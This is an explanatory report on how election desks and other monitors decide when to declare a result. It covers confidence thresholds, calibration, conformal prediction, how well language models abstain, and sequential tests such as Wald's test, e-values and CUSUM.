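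The Democrat eventually wins by 16 points, so an accurate estimate would justify a call at the first update, when the Democrat trails by 44 in the raw count. A real desk would be rash to make that call, because vote splits in the invented counties are unusually stable. In each of the five counties that report first, the split at the first update is within 0.1 points of the split at the twelfth. The example therefore leaves out both problems, those caused by the order of precincts and those caused by the order of voting methods. If the 500 simulated nights were generated the same way, their errors are too small.

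The multiplier is another weak point. Only two or three of 500 simulated nights fall in the worst 0.5%, so the 99.5% figure depends much more on the assumed bell curve than on observed errors. Past elections include the awkward counting orders that the simulation lacks, but there are far fewer past elections than simulated nights, and they can't show the effect of an unprecedented change in voting habits.

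### Working out whether the trailing candidate can catch up

As the count nears its end, a desk can rely more on arithmetic. Suppose the leader is ahead by L votes and U votes for the two candidates are still out. If the trailing candidate wins a share s of those, that candidate gains sU votes and the leader gains (1 − s)U. The gap closes by the difference, (2s − 1)U, so the trailing candidate overtakes only if

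(2s − 1)U > L, which rearranges to s > 1/2 + L/(2U).

In a hypothetical two-candidate race, the leader is 12,000 votes ahead and 60,000 mail ballots are uncounted. The trailing candidate needs more than 60% of them to win, because a 60–40 split would gain exactly 12,000 votes and tie the race. So far this candidate has won 54% of the counted mail ballots. At that rate, the remaining ballots would narrow the gap by 4,800 votes, and the leader would win by 7,200.

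Whether the lead is safe depends on where the outstanding ballots come from. If the trailing candidate wins 80% of 20,000 ballots from one city and, as before, 54% of the other 40,000, that candidate gets 62.7% of the outstanding ballots and wins by 3,200 votes. The result also depends on U. If officials have undercounted the outstanding ballots and there are actually 100,000, the share the trailing candidate needs falls from 60% to 56%. The leader is safe regardless of how the remaining ballots split only if U is no larger than L.

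Election desks work hard to find out how many ballots remain and who cast them. There is usually no exact official figure once counting has begun, so the Associated Press estimates turnout in every race and tracks the count against that estimate (Yoon, *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years*, 2024). In the tightest races, AP may ask election officials directly how many ballots they have left (KERA News, *How does AP call races?*, 2024).

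### A number or a question

Some American election desks have expressed their standard for calling a race as a probability. According to NBC News' *How We Call Races on Election Night 2020* (2020), the desk projects no race until it is at least 99.5% confident of the winner. ABC's political director, Rick Klein, gives the same figure in ABC7 New York's *How ABC News makes its Election Day projections*. He calls it a mathematical certainty, but 99.5% confidence still leaves a 0.5% chance of error.

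AP calls a race once it determines that no trailing candidate can still catch up. David Scott, who runs its election operation, told KERA News that AP aims to be right "100% of the time". He repeated this before the 2026 midterms in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026), adding that AP was not trying to be first.

The two standards are closer than they sound. In 2024 AP called West Virginia, Indiana and Kentucky for Donald Trump and Vermont for Kamala Harris as the last polls closed, and it made some of its poll-closing calls before officials had released any votes. The catch-up formula can't rule out a candidate when no votes have been reported. Yoon (2024), in *How the AP is able to declare winners*, explains that AP relies instead on a long record of lopsided results, checked against AP VoteCast, its survey of voters and nonvoters. If the survey departs from the state's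 usual pattern, AP doesn't call the race at poll closing. This is sensible, but it amounts to judging that an upset is extremely improbable, and AP doesn't publish a probability threshold for that judgment.

AP's record gives a rough idea of that number. WBUR's *How the AP calls election winners* (2024) reports that AP declared winners in more than 2,500 contested races in the 2024 primaries and got two wrong, both for state legislatures. In one, officials had released incorrect results, which has historically been the main cause of AP's mistakes. A desk that made 2,500 calls at exactly 99.5% confidence would expect 12 or 13 errors. The comparison favors AP, however, because most races are easy and any desk calls those with far more than its minimum confidence.

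Outsiders can check a published confidence level. Decision Desk HQ, a company that sells election results and projections, requires more than 99.9999% confidence, which allows less than one error in a million. The company also lists four projections that it has retracted in federal or statewide races. At that rate, four errors would be expected in about four million projections, so the stated confidence is plainly too high. The company deserves credit for publishing the list, and outsiders would have missed this fault if the company had promised certainty instead of giving a number.

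The advantage of AP's question is that it directs attention to the ballots that could still change the result. A model can produce a probability of 99.5% from a bad turnout estimate without anyone noticing. AP also adds checks that don't depend on a probability. For the most important close races, every member of the decision team has to agree. If one candidate has a large lead but past results or survey data point the other way, AP reviews the count before declaring a winner.

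### Margin rules and recounts

As a rule of thumb, AP may decline to call a race if the top two candidates are within 0.5 percentage points. On election night, it may also leave a state legislative race uncalled if the margin is under two points or 100 votes. In 2020 it also had a 1,000-vote guideline for the U.S. House, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Associated Press determines election results* (2020).

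Half a point is a generous allowance for a recount. ABC News' *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections* reports that the margin changed by an average of 0.03 points across 36 statewide recounts since 2000, and by 0.11 points at most. AP has loosened its rules accordingly. In 2020 it would not call a race heading for a mandatory recount, but by 2024 it would if the lead in votes was too large for a recount to overturn. Its example is Wisconsin in 2020, where Biden led by less than one point but by more than 20,000 votes, and a recount in the state's two most populous counties changed the gap by 87 votes.

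Neither NBC nor AP calls a race while people can still vote in it. In a state with two time zones, such as Florida or Texas, both wait for the later closing time, even though most of the state may already be reporting results. They wait however confident they are of the result, because the rule is meant to protect voters from being told that their race is over, not to improve accuracy.

### What the labels mean

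NBC News and WBUR explain the labels that NBC and AP use when they are not ready to name a winner. The same words can mean different things at the two organizations.

| Label | NBC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to call | One candidate may be well ahead, but the desk has not reached its statistical standard, or there is too little data to tell | Officials are still counting regular ballots |
| Too close to call | The desk is statistically confident that the final margin will be under five points | Only provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots remain, and there is no clear winner |
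| Projected winner | The desk has projected that the candidate will win | Not used |
| Apparent winner | The desk has projected a winner, but the outcome may depend on a recount or on confirming the reported results | Not used |

With a third of the ballots uncounted, NBC could label a race heading for a four-point margin "too close to call" while AP labels it "too early to call." NBC's label is a forecast of the margin, while AP's describes the stage of the count. AP's label is easier to verify because anyone can ask whether officials are still counting. NBC's "apparent winner" label is useful because viewers can learn from it which remaining doubt could undo the projection.

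AP declares that a party has won control of the House only after it has declared 218 individual winners for that party. It doesn't use a national model to predict which party will win.

### Races left open in November 2026

A week after the midterms of 3 November 2026, AP still had more than a dozen races to call. The radio station Rewind 105.1 carried AP's report on what was delaying some of them.

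The race for governor of Alaska shows how strict it can be to ask whether the trailing candidate could still catch up. With about 76% of the vote counted, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins led Bernadette Wilson by 49.6% to 28.9%. Alaska uses ranked-choice voting, so if nobody wins a majority, officials eliminate the weaker candidates and transfer their ballots to the voters' next choices. The other candidates held 21.5% of the vote, slightly more than the gap of 20.7 points, so Wilson could in theory still win by collecting nearly all of those transfers. Such a one-sided transfer is very unlikely, and a desk that requires 99.5% confidence might well have called the race.

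In the Senate race in the same state, Mary Peltola led Dan Sullivan by about 2,500 votes and was just over one point short of a majority. The race would have remained open under either standard, because nearly a quarter of the vote was still uncounted and transfers could also affect the result.

Some races were still open with almost all votes counted. In Minnesota's 1st District and Tennessee's 4th, about 300 votes separated the candidates, with an estimated 99% of the vote counted in Minnesota. If about 300,000 people voted in such a district, the last 1% would be about 3,000 ballots, and the trailing candidate would need only 55% of them to catch up. The Kansas race for governor called for caution for a different reason: the candidates were within one point, and the state had ordered a hand count of selected ballots as an audit.

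In Mississippi, Democrat Scott Colom led Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican, by about 2,600 votes on the Tuesday after the election. State officials had processed some 14,200 provisional ballots and accepted about 80%, or 11,360. Another 2,700 mail ballots had not come back. If all of these ballots, and no others, remained to be counted, Hyde-Smith needed about 59% of them to catch up. If none of the mail ballots arrived in time, she needed about 61% of the accepted provisional ballots.

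The race was hard to call because nobody knew exactly how many ballots remained. Mississippi has no central system for reporting votes, so AP had to contact each of the 82 counties. It declared Colom the winner the next day (Associated Press, *Why AP Called the Mississippi Senate Race for Scott Colom*, 2026). ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) credited the call to AP but reported that AP "projects" a Colom win, a word AP deliberately avoids.

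## Testing whether the system's confidence can be trusted

Edison Research, a polling firm, told 9News that, like NBC and ABC, it requires 99.5% confidence before it projects a winner. If the races a decision desk rates at 99.5% are really only 98% certain, the desk will make four times as many false calls at that threshold as it intended. The stated threshold doesn't reveal this error, so the desk can find it only by comparing its stated confidence with how often its projected winners actually won.

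### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A monitor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. The table uses ten invented cases to show how calibration relates to coverage (the share of cases the monitor answers) and selective risk (its error rate on those cases). In each row, the last two columns give coverage and selective risk if the monitor answers that case and every case above it.

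| Case | Stated confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 95% | No | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 85% | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 80% | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 70% | No | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 60% | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 55% | No | 100% | 30% |

The average confidence is 83%, but only seven of the ten answers are right, so the monitor is overconfident by about 13 points. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If confidence were a good guide to accuracy, selective risk would fall steadily as the threshold rose. Here a threshold of 80% gives one error in seven answers, or 14%. Raising it to 95% drops three correct answers and keeps the error, so selective risk rises to 25%.

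The curve depends only on the order of the cases. Engineers could lower all ten confidence figures until they averaged 70%, and the curve would stay the same as long as the order did. A monitor that gave 70% for every case would be perfectly calibrated on these ten but useless for deciding which of them to announce. A public threshold requires both an order that separates sound conclusions from doubtful ones and confidence figures accurate enough for the organisation to set the threshold according to the consequences of a mistake.

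Researchers often summarise all this in a single score. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Schneider and colleagues prove that this score does not consistently rank models by their value for yes-or-no decisions. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), does rank them consistently, but only for someone to whom every threshold from 0 to 100% matters equally. For an organisation that makes declarations only at a 99.5% threshold, a good overall score is little evidence that the system performs well at that threshold.

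### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Only three answers support the 97% threshold that looks perfect in the ten-case example. Anyone who tries many thresholds on the same past cases will find some that look good by luck. Several methods account for this luck, and all of them need past cases with known outcomes that the engineers did not use to build the monitor.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the strictest form of selective classification in 2010. Their system starts with a fixed set of possible rules, discards every rule that gets a past case wrong, and answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree. If the set contains a perfect rule, that rule is never discarded, so every answer the system gives is correct. A perfect rule seldom exists in practice, because two races can look identical at 10 p.m. and end differently.

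In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed limiting selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, instead of requiring no errors. The user chooses the limit, say 2%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it because the past cases were unrepresentative, say 5%. The procedure then tries a series of cut-offs on the confidence score. For each one, it counts the answers and errors among the past cases and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for the number of cut-offs tried. Of the cut-offs whose bound is within the limit, it keeps the one that answers the most cases. If past and future cases are independent draws from the same source, selective risk will stay within 2% with a probability of at least 95%. The scores need not be calibrated, because the method uses only their order.

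Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk developed, produces a range instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model has predicted the margin in 99 past races, and an analyst wants ranges that contain the true margin at least 90% of the time:

1. Record how far each of the 99 predictions was from the result.
2. Sort these errors by size and take the 90th smallest.
3. Add that amount to the prediction for the new race, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

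*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains why this works. With the new race's error added to the other 99, there are 100 errors. If the races are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely, the new error is equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the ten largest, and so outside the range, at most 10% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces very wide ranges. A strict target also requires many past cases, and at 99.5% the procedure needs at least 199 to produce a finite range.

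The guarantee applies to all races together. A desk that calls a race whenever the whole range favours one candidate acts on only some of the ranges, and the failures may be concentrated among those. If 100 of 1,000 races have failed ranges and the desk calls 400 races, up to 100 of its calls could rest on a failed range.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) briefly reviews two newer methods that let the user limit a chosen kind of error directly. One of them, Learn-then-Test, assumes that each candidate threshold breaks the limit and tests that assumption on the past cases. It accepts a threshold only if the test rejects the assumption after a correction for the number of tests. If the past cases are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, every accepted threshold meets the limit. The limit can apply to almost any measure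 of error, including selective risk.

Conformal risk control is simpler, but it guarantees only that the error stays within the limit on average. It requires exchangeable cases and a bounded measure of error that never rises as the threshold rises. One such measure is false declarations as a share of all cases, including those in which the monitor made no declaration. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the user picks the lowest threshold that would have produced at most nine false declarations. As a safety margin, the method adds one imaginary case and counts it as an error, which brings the total to ten in 1,000, or exactly 1%. The method can't limit selective risk, because that may rise with the threshold, as it does in the ten-case example.

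These guarantees apply to a monitor that judges each case once, so a monitor that checks the same race every few minutes needs a further correction.

### How much history a strict threshold needs

If a monitor's declarations are wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance that n independent declarations are all correct is 0.995ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% when n reaches 598. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.5% therefore takes 598 declarations with no errors. If one declaration is wrong, it takes 947 in total.

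| Accuracy to be shown | Declarations needed, with no error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

For strict limits, the number of error-free declarations required is roughly three divided by the permitted error rate. Good systems can easily fail this test. If the limit is 0.5%, a system with a true error rate of 0.1% still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in the 598 declarations required.

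An American presidential election has 51 contests, counting each state and the District of Columbia once, so 598 calls take twelve elections, which span 44 years. The voting methods and the model will change in that time. The calls are also not independent, as the networks' shared mistakes in Florida showed.

Easy cases make a record look stronger than it is. AP made two errors in more than 2,500 primary races, which puts its average error rate below about 0.25% with 95% confidence, but the rate could be higher for calls made with a one-point lead. *Forecasting Elections from Partial Information Using a Bayesian Model* (2021) describes a method for calling races during a count. The method was right in 156 of 157 constituencies with final margins above 10,000 votes, a success rate of 99.4%, but its true error rate in such races could still be up to 3%. These races were also easier to call,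 and nobody could have picked them out in advance because final margins are unknown during the count.

Rare events provide too few cases for a reliable test. A monitor that makes one declaration a year would take almost six centuries to make 598. Even a volcano model that caught five eruptions out of five could still miss 45% of them in the long run. Quiet days are far more common than eruptions, so operators can measure the model's false alarm rate on quiet days much more precisely than the share of eruptions it misses. They can also test it on simulated events, but the results are only as good as the simulation.

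An organisation in this position should claim less confidence. A record of 59 correct declarations supports a figure of 95%, but not a higher or more precise one. If the stakes require more certainty than the record can support, the organisation also needs independent evidence.

### The Washington Post's election-night model

*The Washington Post* has used conformal prediction to show readers how uncertain a result still was. Its first live model, which used a different method, estimated turnout in Virginia's 2019 legislative elections. Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2019), in *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*, report that they wanted 95% of results to fall inside the model's ranges. With three-quarters of precincts reporting, only 86% of House of Delegates results and 81% of state Senate results did. Rural precincts generally report before urban ones, and Bronner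 and colleagues suspect that turnout was especially high in the late-reporting cities.

For the 2020 presidential election, the Post adopted a technique from Stanford University that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression, which estimates a low and a high value instead of an average. The model compared the votes in counties that had finished counting with their 2016 votes, then estimated a plausible range of change for counties with similar populations. The conformal step adjusted the range according to how well such ranges fitted finished counties. The model then applied the adjusted ranges to the unfinished counties and combined them into state and national ranges.

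This procedure needs a representative sample, which early returns don't provide. Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* explains that the first counts usually come from small communities with more in-person voting. Counties in the east also tend to report before those in the west. The model's developers, Lenny Bronner and John Cherian, therefore had to assume that a change since 2016 in one county would also appear in similar counties. They tested the model on every presidential election from 1992 onwards and found that its predictions closely matched the results.

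*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* shows how large the error can be without such an adjustment. The researchers treated the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as the early returns of 2020 and used them to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 others. Ranges meant to contain 90% of the results contained only 74% or 78%, depending on the type of regression. Giving more weight to eastern counties that resembled the county being predicted raised the figure to between 82% and 84%, but the failure rate was still at least one and a half times the intended 10%. The test exaggerates the usual problem, since some western counties report before the last eastern ones, but it shows that matching counties by their populations removes only part of the error.

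Another remedy is to adjust the prediction ranges during the night. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) widens them after a miss and narrows them after a success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near the target even when the data drift. Because the ranges widen only after a miss, the method suits a stream of county predictions better than one irreversible call.

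The Post's team later judged its earlier model unstable. *Election modeling in 2024*, by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, describes a replacement that blends two predictions for each county. One comes from the counties that have finished counting. The other extends the county's own partial count, corrected for how other partial counts in the same state have shifted. The new model still assumes that the errors remaining after fitting are independent between counties. A late statewide swing that both predictions missed would violate that assumption, and it is the kind of error that leads to a miscall.

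The Post's director of engineering, Jeremy Bowers, said that the tool was not designed to call races (Axios, *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome*, 2020). That was a sensible restriction. The 2024 version aims for ranges that contain the final result 90% of the time. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a candidate whose range just excludes a tie has a 95% chance of winning. Every major decision desk requires far more certainty than that.

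### How well language models' confidence tracks their errors

Language models can also work as monitors, reading messages or reports and giving a judgment with a stated confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of these models' overconfidence to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

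They propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula) and 9 for 90%. For 99.5% it would be 199, which matches the cost ratio that such a threshold implies.

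Putting the rule in the instructions doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a target of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, the target made almost no difference to whether they gave it.

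These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites later work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answered. In *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), two mid-sized models that process both images and text answered at least 98% of the questions whether the instructions required 25% or 80% confidence. Both were right more than 80% of the time, so answering most questions was reasonable, but the change in instructions had almost no effect.

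A safer design keeps the threshold out of the prompt. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a calibrated probability using questions with known answers, and used ordinary code to compare that probability with the target. With this design, raising the target can never lead to more answers. The design also scored clearly better at a target of 50%. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at a target of 75% than simply offering the option to abstain. An organisation would therefore have to calibrate such a monitor on its own cases.

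The reliability of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, now a generation or more old, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 scored worse than the random guesser. A model can improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly or by judging its own errors better, so the ranking mixes the two skills. Scoring worse than random guessing is damning either way, because a model could have avoided it by admitting ignorance.

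The newest large measurement of abstention is AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The revised test of October 2026 leaves out questions that had become too easy, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

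The published figures also make it possible to work out how two of these models reached their scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or answered only in part | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 7% | 24% |

Fable got more questions right, but when it did not have the right answer it usually gave a wrong one, whereas Carbon usually did not answer. Carbon's behaviour is much better for a monitor that makes public declarations, although its selective risk of 7% is still 14 times what a 99.5% threshold allows. The test is also lenient, because deducting one point for an error corresponds to a confidence target of only 50%. If the same answers were scored with a 90% target, which deducts nine points per error, Carbon would keep a positive score and Fable would score far below a model that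 never answers. With a 99.5% target, both would score far below such a model.

Developers can train models to abstain more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on questions that it sometimes answers wrongly and sometimes abstains from, so that it can learn the difference between the two responses. The report warns that too much abstention makes a model safe but unhelpful. In a monitor that guards against a real danger, however, too much abstention is also unsafe because the monitor misses events it should report.

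### When abstaining does not help

Declining to answer improves a monitor's accuracy only if the monitor is right less often on the cases it drops than on the ones it keeps. Doku states as a theorem that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the answers in every band of confidence are right no more often than the answers above that band. Accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of accuracy inside the band and accuracy above it, so dropping the band raises the average if the band is less accurate than the answers above it and lowers the average if the band is more accurate.

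The ten-case example violates the condition. The three answers with confidence between 80% and 90% were all right, while one of the four with higher confidence was wrong. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone. In ten cases the pattern may be chance, but if it persists over thousands of cases, a stricter threshold makes the declarations less reliable.

Doku acknowledges that the theorem is simple, and the paper is more useful for its evidence on when the condition fails. Abstention worked well when a system was uncertain because it had little data, for example about a new customer, but badly when conditions had changed. In a test on film ratings split by date, Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings, and raising the threshold made accuracy fall as often as abstaining at random did. Measures based on recent activity, or on disagreement between several models, did better but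 did not remove the problem. Election desks face a similar danger when a county's long voting history gives a model high confidence but its voters have just switched to voting by mail.

Other monitors show the same weakness in new settings. Inácio and colleagues built a system to predict which forecasts would go wrong. It ranked the errors well on the kind of data it had learned from, but less well on other collections. Retraining it on 30% of the new data recovered much of the lost performance. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses video, heart rate and skin signals to detect when a driver is under heavy demand. Letting it abstain and trigger a safety response instead cut unsafe misses from 17.4% to about 5%. But a cut-off chosen on one set of data did not reliably give the same balance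 of errors in the groups for which the system worked worst.

Engineers can look for this problem before a launch by building the monitor on older cases and testing it on the most recent ones. A random split would hide the problem, because both halves would contain the same mix of old and new conditions. Engineers should also check the results separately for each important group, since a good average can conceal a bad cut-off for one of them. However, the test covers only changes that have already happened. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, if a new case is nothing like the earlier ones, no method can guarantee its error rate without further assumptions.

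## Allowing for repeated looks at arriving evidence

A test that gives a false positive 5% of the time will do so more often if someone runs it repeatedly and stops at the first positive result. Statisticians studied this effect for medical trials, in which doctors check results as they come in and want to stop once one of two treatments is clearly better. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how quickly the risk of a false positive grows. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates this risk for two equally good treatments, using the usual 5% level at each look at the data.

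| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. With repeated looks, the risk grows more slowly because each look reuses the earlier data, but it still approaches 100% as the number of looks increases. A monitor that checks once a minute for twelve hours looks 720 times, so its chance of a false positive is about one in two.

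Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look. A level of 1.58% at each of five looks keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, and for ten looks the level is 1.06%. By the fifth analysis in one lymphoma trial, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. That difference is significant in a single test at 5% but not at 1.58%, so Pocock calls it interesting but inconclusive. The remedy works only if the organisers fix the number of looks in advance, which is impossible for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

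A threshold on a probability can fail in the same way. Suppose a condition is true in 500 of 1,000 cases, and a single check gives a positive reading in 20% of the true cases and 0.1% of the false ones. Checking every case once gives, on average, 100 correct positives and 0.5 false ones, so about 99.5% of positives are correct. If the monitor instead makes 100 independent checks of each case and declares at the first positive, it declares practically all of the true cases but also about 48 of the false ones, so nearly 9% of its declarations are wrong.

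The monitor was well calibrated at each check, but it failed to account for the negative readings, each of which makes the condition a little less likely. After 20 negatives in a row, one positive raises the probability to only about 70%. A probability that correctly combines all the evidence so far avoids this problem, however often anyone looks at it. That is why declarations at the 90% threshold in the earlier example of 10,000 cases were right about nine times in ten, as long as the monitor had the right base rate.

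### Wald's test

A sequential test is a decision rule that keeps its error guarantee when the monitor examines the evidence repeatedly as it arrives. Election desks received a recommendation to adopt such rules in 2001. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It works as follows:

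1. Choose α, the acceptable chance of declaring a condition that is false, and β, the acceptable chance of dismissing one that is true.
2. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. After each reading, multiply the ratio by the probability of that reading if the condition is true, divided by its probability if the condition is false.
4. Declare when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, dismiss the case when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise keep watching.

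With α at 0.005 and β at 0.05, the upper boundary is 0.95/0.005, or 190, and the lower one is about 0.05. The upper boundary limits false declarations because any series of readings that ends there is at least 190 times as likely in a true case as in a false one. The same bound holds for all such series combined, so a declaration is at least 190 times as likely in a true case as in a false one. If the monitor declares 95% of true cases, it can declare at most 0.5% of false ones.

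In the next example, a reading is positive 60% of the time if the condition is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive reading therefore multiplies the ratio by 3, and a negative one halves it.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 | 20.3 | 60.8 | 182 | 91 | 273 |

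The monitor falls just short of the boundary at the eighth check and declares at the tenth. It would have dismissed the case if the first five readings had been negative. By Wald's approximation, it needs about 13 checks on average when the condition is true and 9 when it is false. A test with a fixed number of checks and the same error rates needs about 25. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, though an individual case can take much longer.

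The 0.5% limit applies to the share of false cases that lead to a declaration, not the share of declarations that are false. A ratio of 190 raises a starting probability of 50% to 99.5%, but a starting probability of 1% to only 66%. Reaching 99.5% from 1% requires a ratio of about 19,700, which takes around 12 more checks on average.

### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

Wald's test requires knowing how likely each reading is under both hypotheses. E-values are a more flexible measure of evidence. The hypothesis under test here is that the condition is false, and an e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if that hypothesis is correct. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, cannot go into debt, and bets on each new reading at odds that are fair if the condition is false.

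By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an α of 0.005, the target is $200. If more than one gambler in 200 reached $200 and stopped there, the gamblers would average more than $1 each, which is impossible at fair odds when each starts with $1. A monitor that declares at 200 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, however often it looks. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this makes the method suitable for monitoring a deployed model, because the limit holds whenever, and for whatever reason, the monitoring stops.

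E-values also let an auditor choose what evidence to collect next based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses them this way to test AI systems, and the auditor can stop at any point. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses e-values to detect when software fails to track an object through a video.

How much this delays a declaration depends on how much is known in advance about the evidence. Wald's likelihood ratio is itself an e-value, so if both hypotheses are fully specified, the only change is that the boundary rises from 190 to 200. In the ten-check example, the ratio passes both boundaries at the same check. The delay is longer if nobody knows what the evidence would look like in a true case. A monitor that covers ten possibilities can split its dollar equally between ten bets, but if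 only one of them grows, that bet has to grow 2,000-fold instead of 200-fold. With evidence as strong as in the example, this lengthens the average wait of about 14 checks by up to six.

The bound given by Ville's inequality is also higher than it needs to be. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) accounts exactly for the gap between the bound and the true probability. In its simplest example, a gambler's $1 becomes $4 with a probability of 10%, stays at $1 with a probability of 30%, and is otherwise lost. The inequality puts the chance of reaching $3 at no more than one in three, but the true chance is one in ten. The gap arises partly because winners end with more than $3, partly because the odds are worse than fair, and partly because some gamblers who miss the target still have their $1.

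An operator who commits to stop looking by a certain time can use this slack to lower the threshold and declare sooner at the same error rate. The guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that time. An election desk could reasonably make this commitment, since officials certify the result by a known date, but the operator of a school's security cameras couldn't.

### When the condition begins at an unknown moment

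Wald's test assumes that the condition is either true or false throughout. But many conditions, such as a break-in to a computer system, start partway through monitoring. By then, a monitor using Wald's test would probably have dismissed the case. A monitor without a lower boundary could have built up a month of evidence that all is well, which the new evidence would first have to cancel out.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954, solves this by discarding any net evidence against an alarm. The monitor keeps a score that starts at zero and adds the natural logarithm of each reading's likelihood ratio. It resets the score to zero whenever the score would fall below zero, and raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In the ten-check example, a positive reading would add 1.10 and a negative one would subtract 0.69.

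A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers set the average time between false alarms, γ, instead of a total error rate. They then try to minimise the delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes how the statistician Gary Lorden made this precise by measuring the average delay in the worst case, over every possible starting time and every possible run of earlier readings. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ has a delay of approximately

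ln(γ)/D,

and that no other method can do appreciably better when γ is large. D is the average amount that each reading adds to the score once the condition has begun. The table gives the delay in hours for a monitor that checks hourly.

| False alarms allowed | D = 0.1 per hour | D = 0.5 per hour | D = 2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 66 | 13 | 3 |
| One a year | 91 | 18 | 5 |
| One a century | 137 | 27 | 7 |

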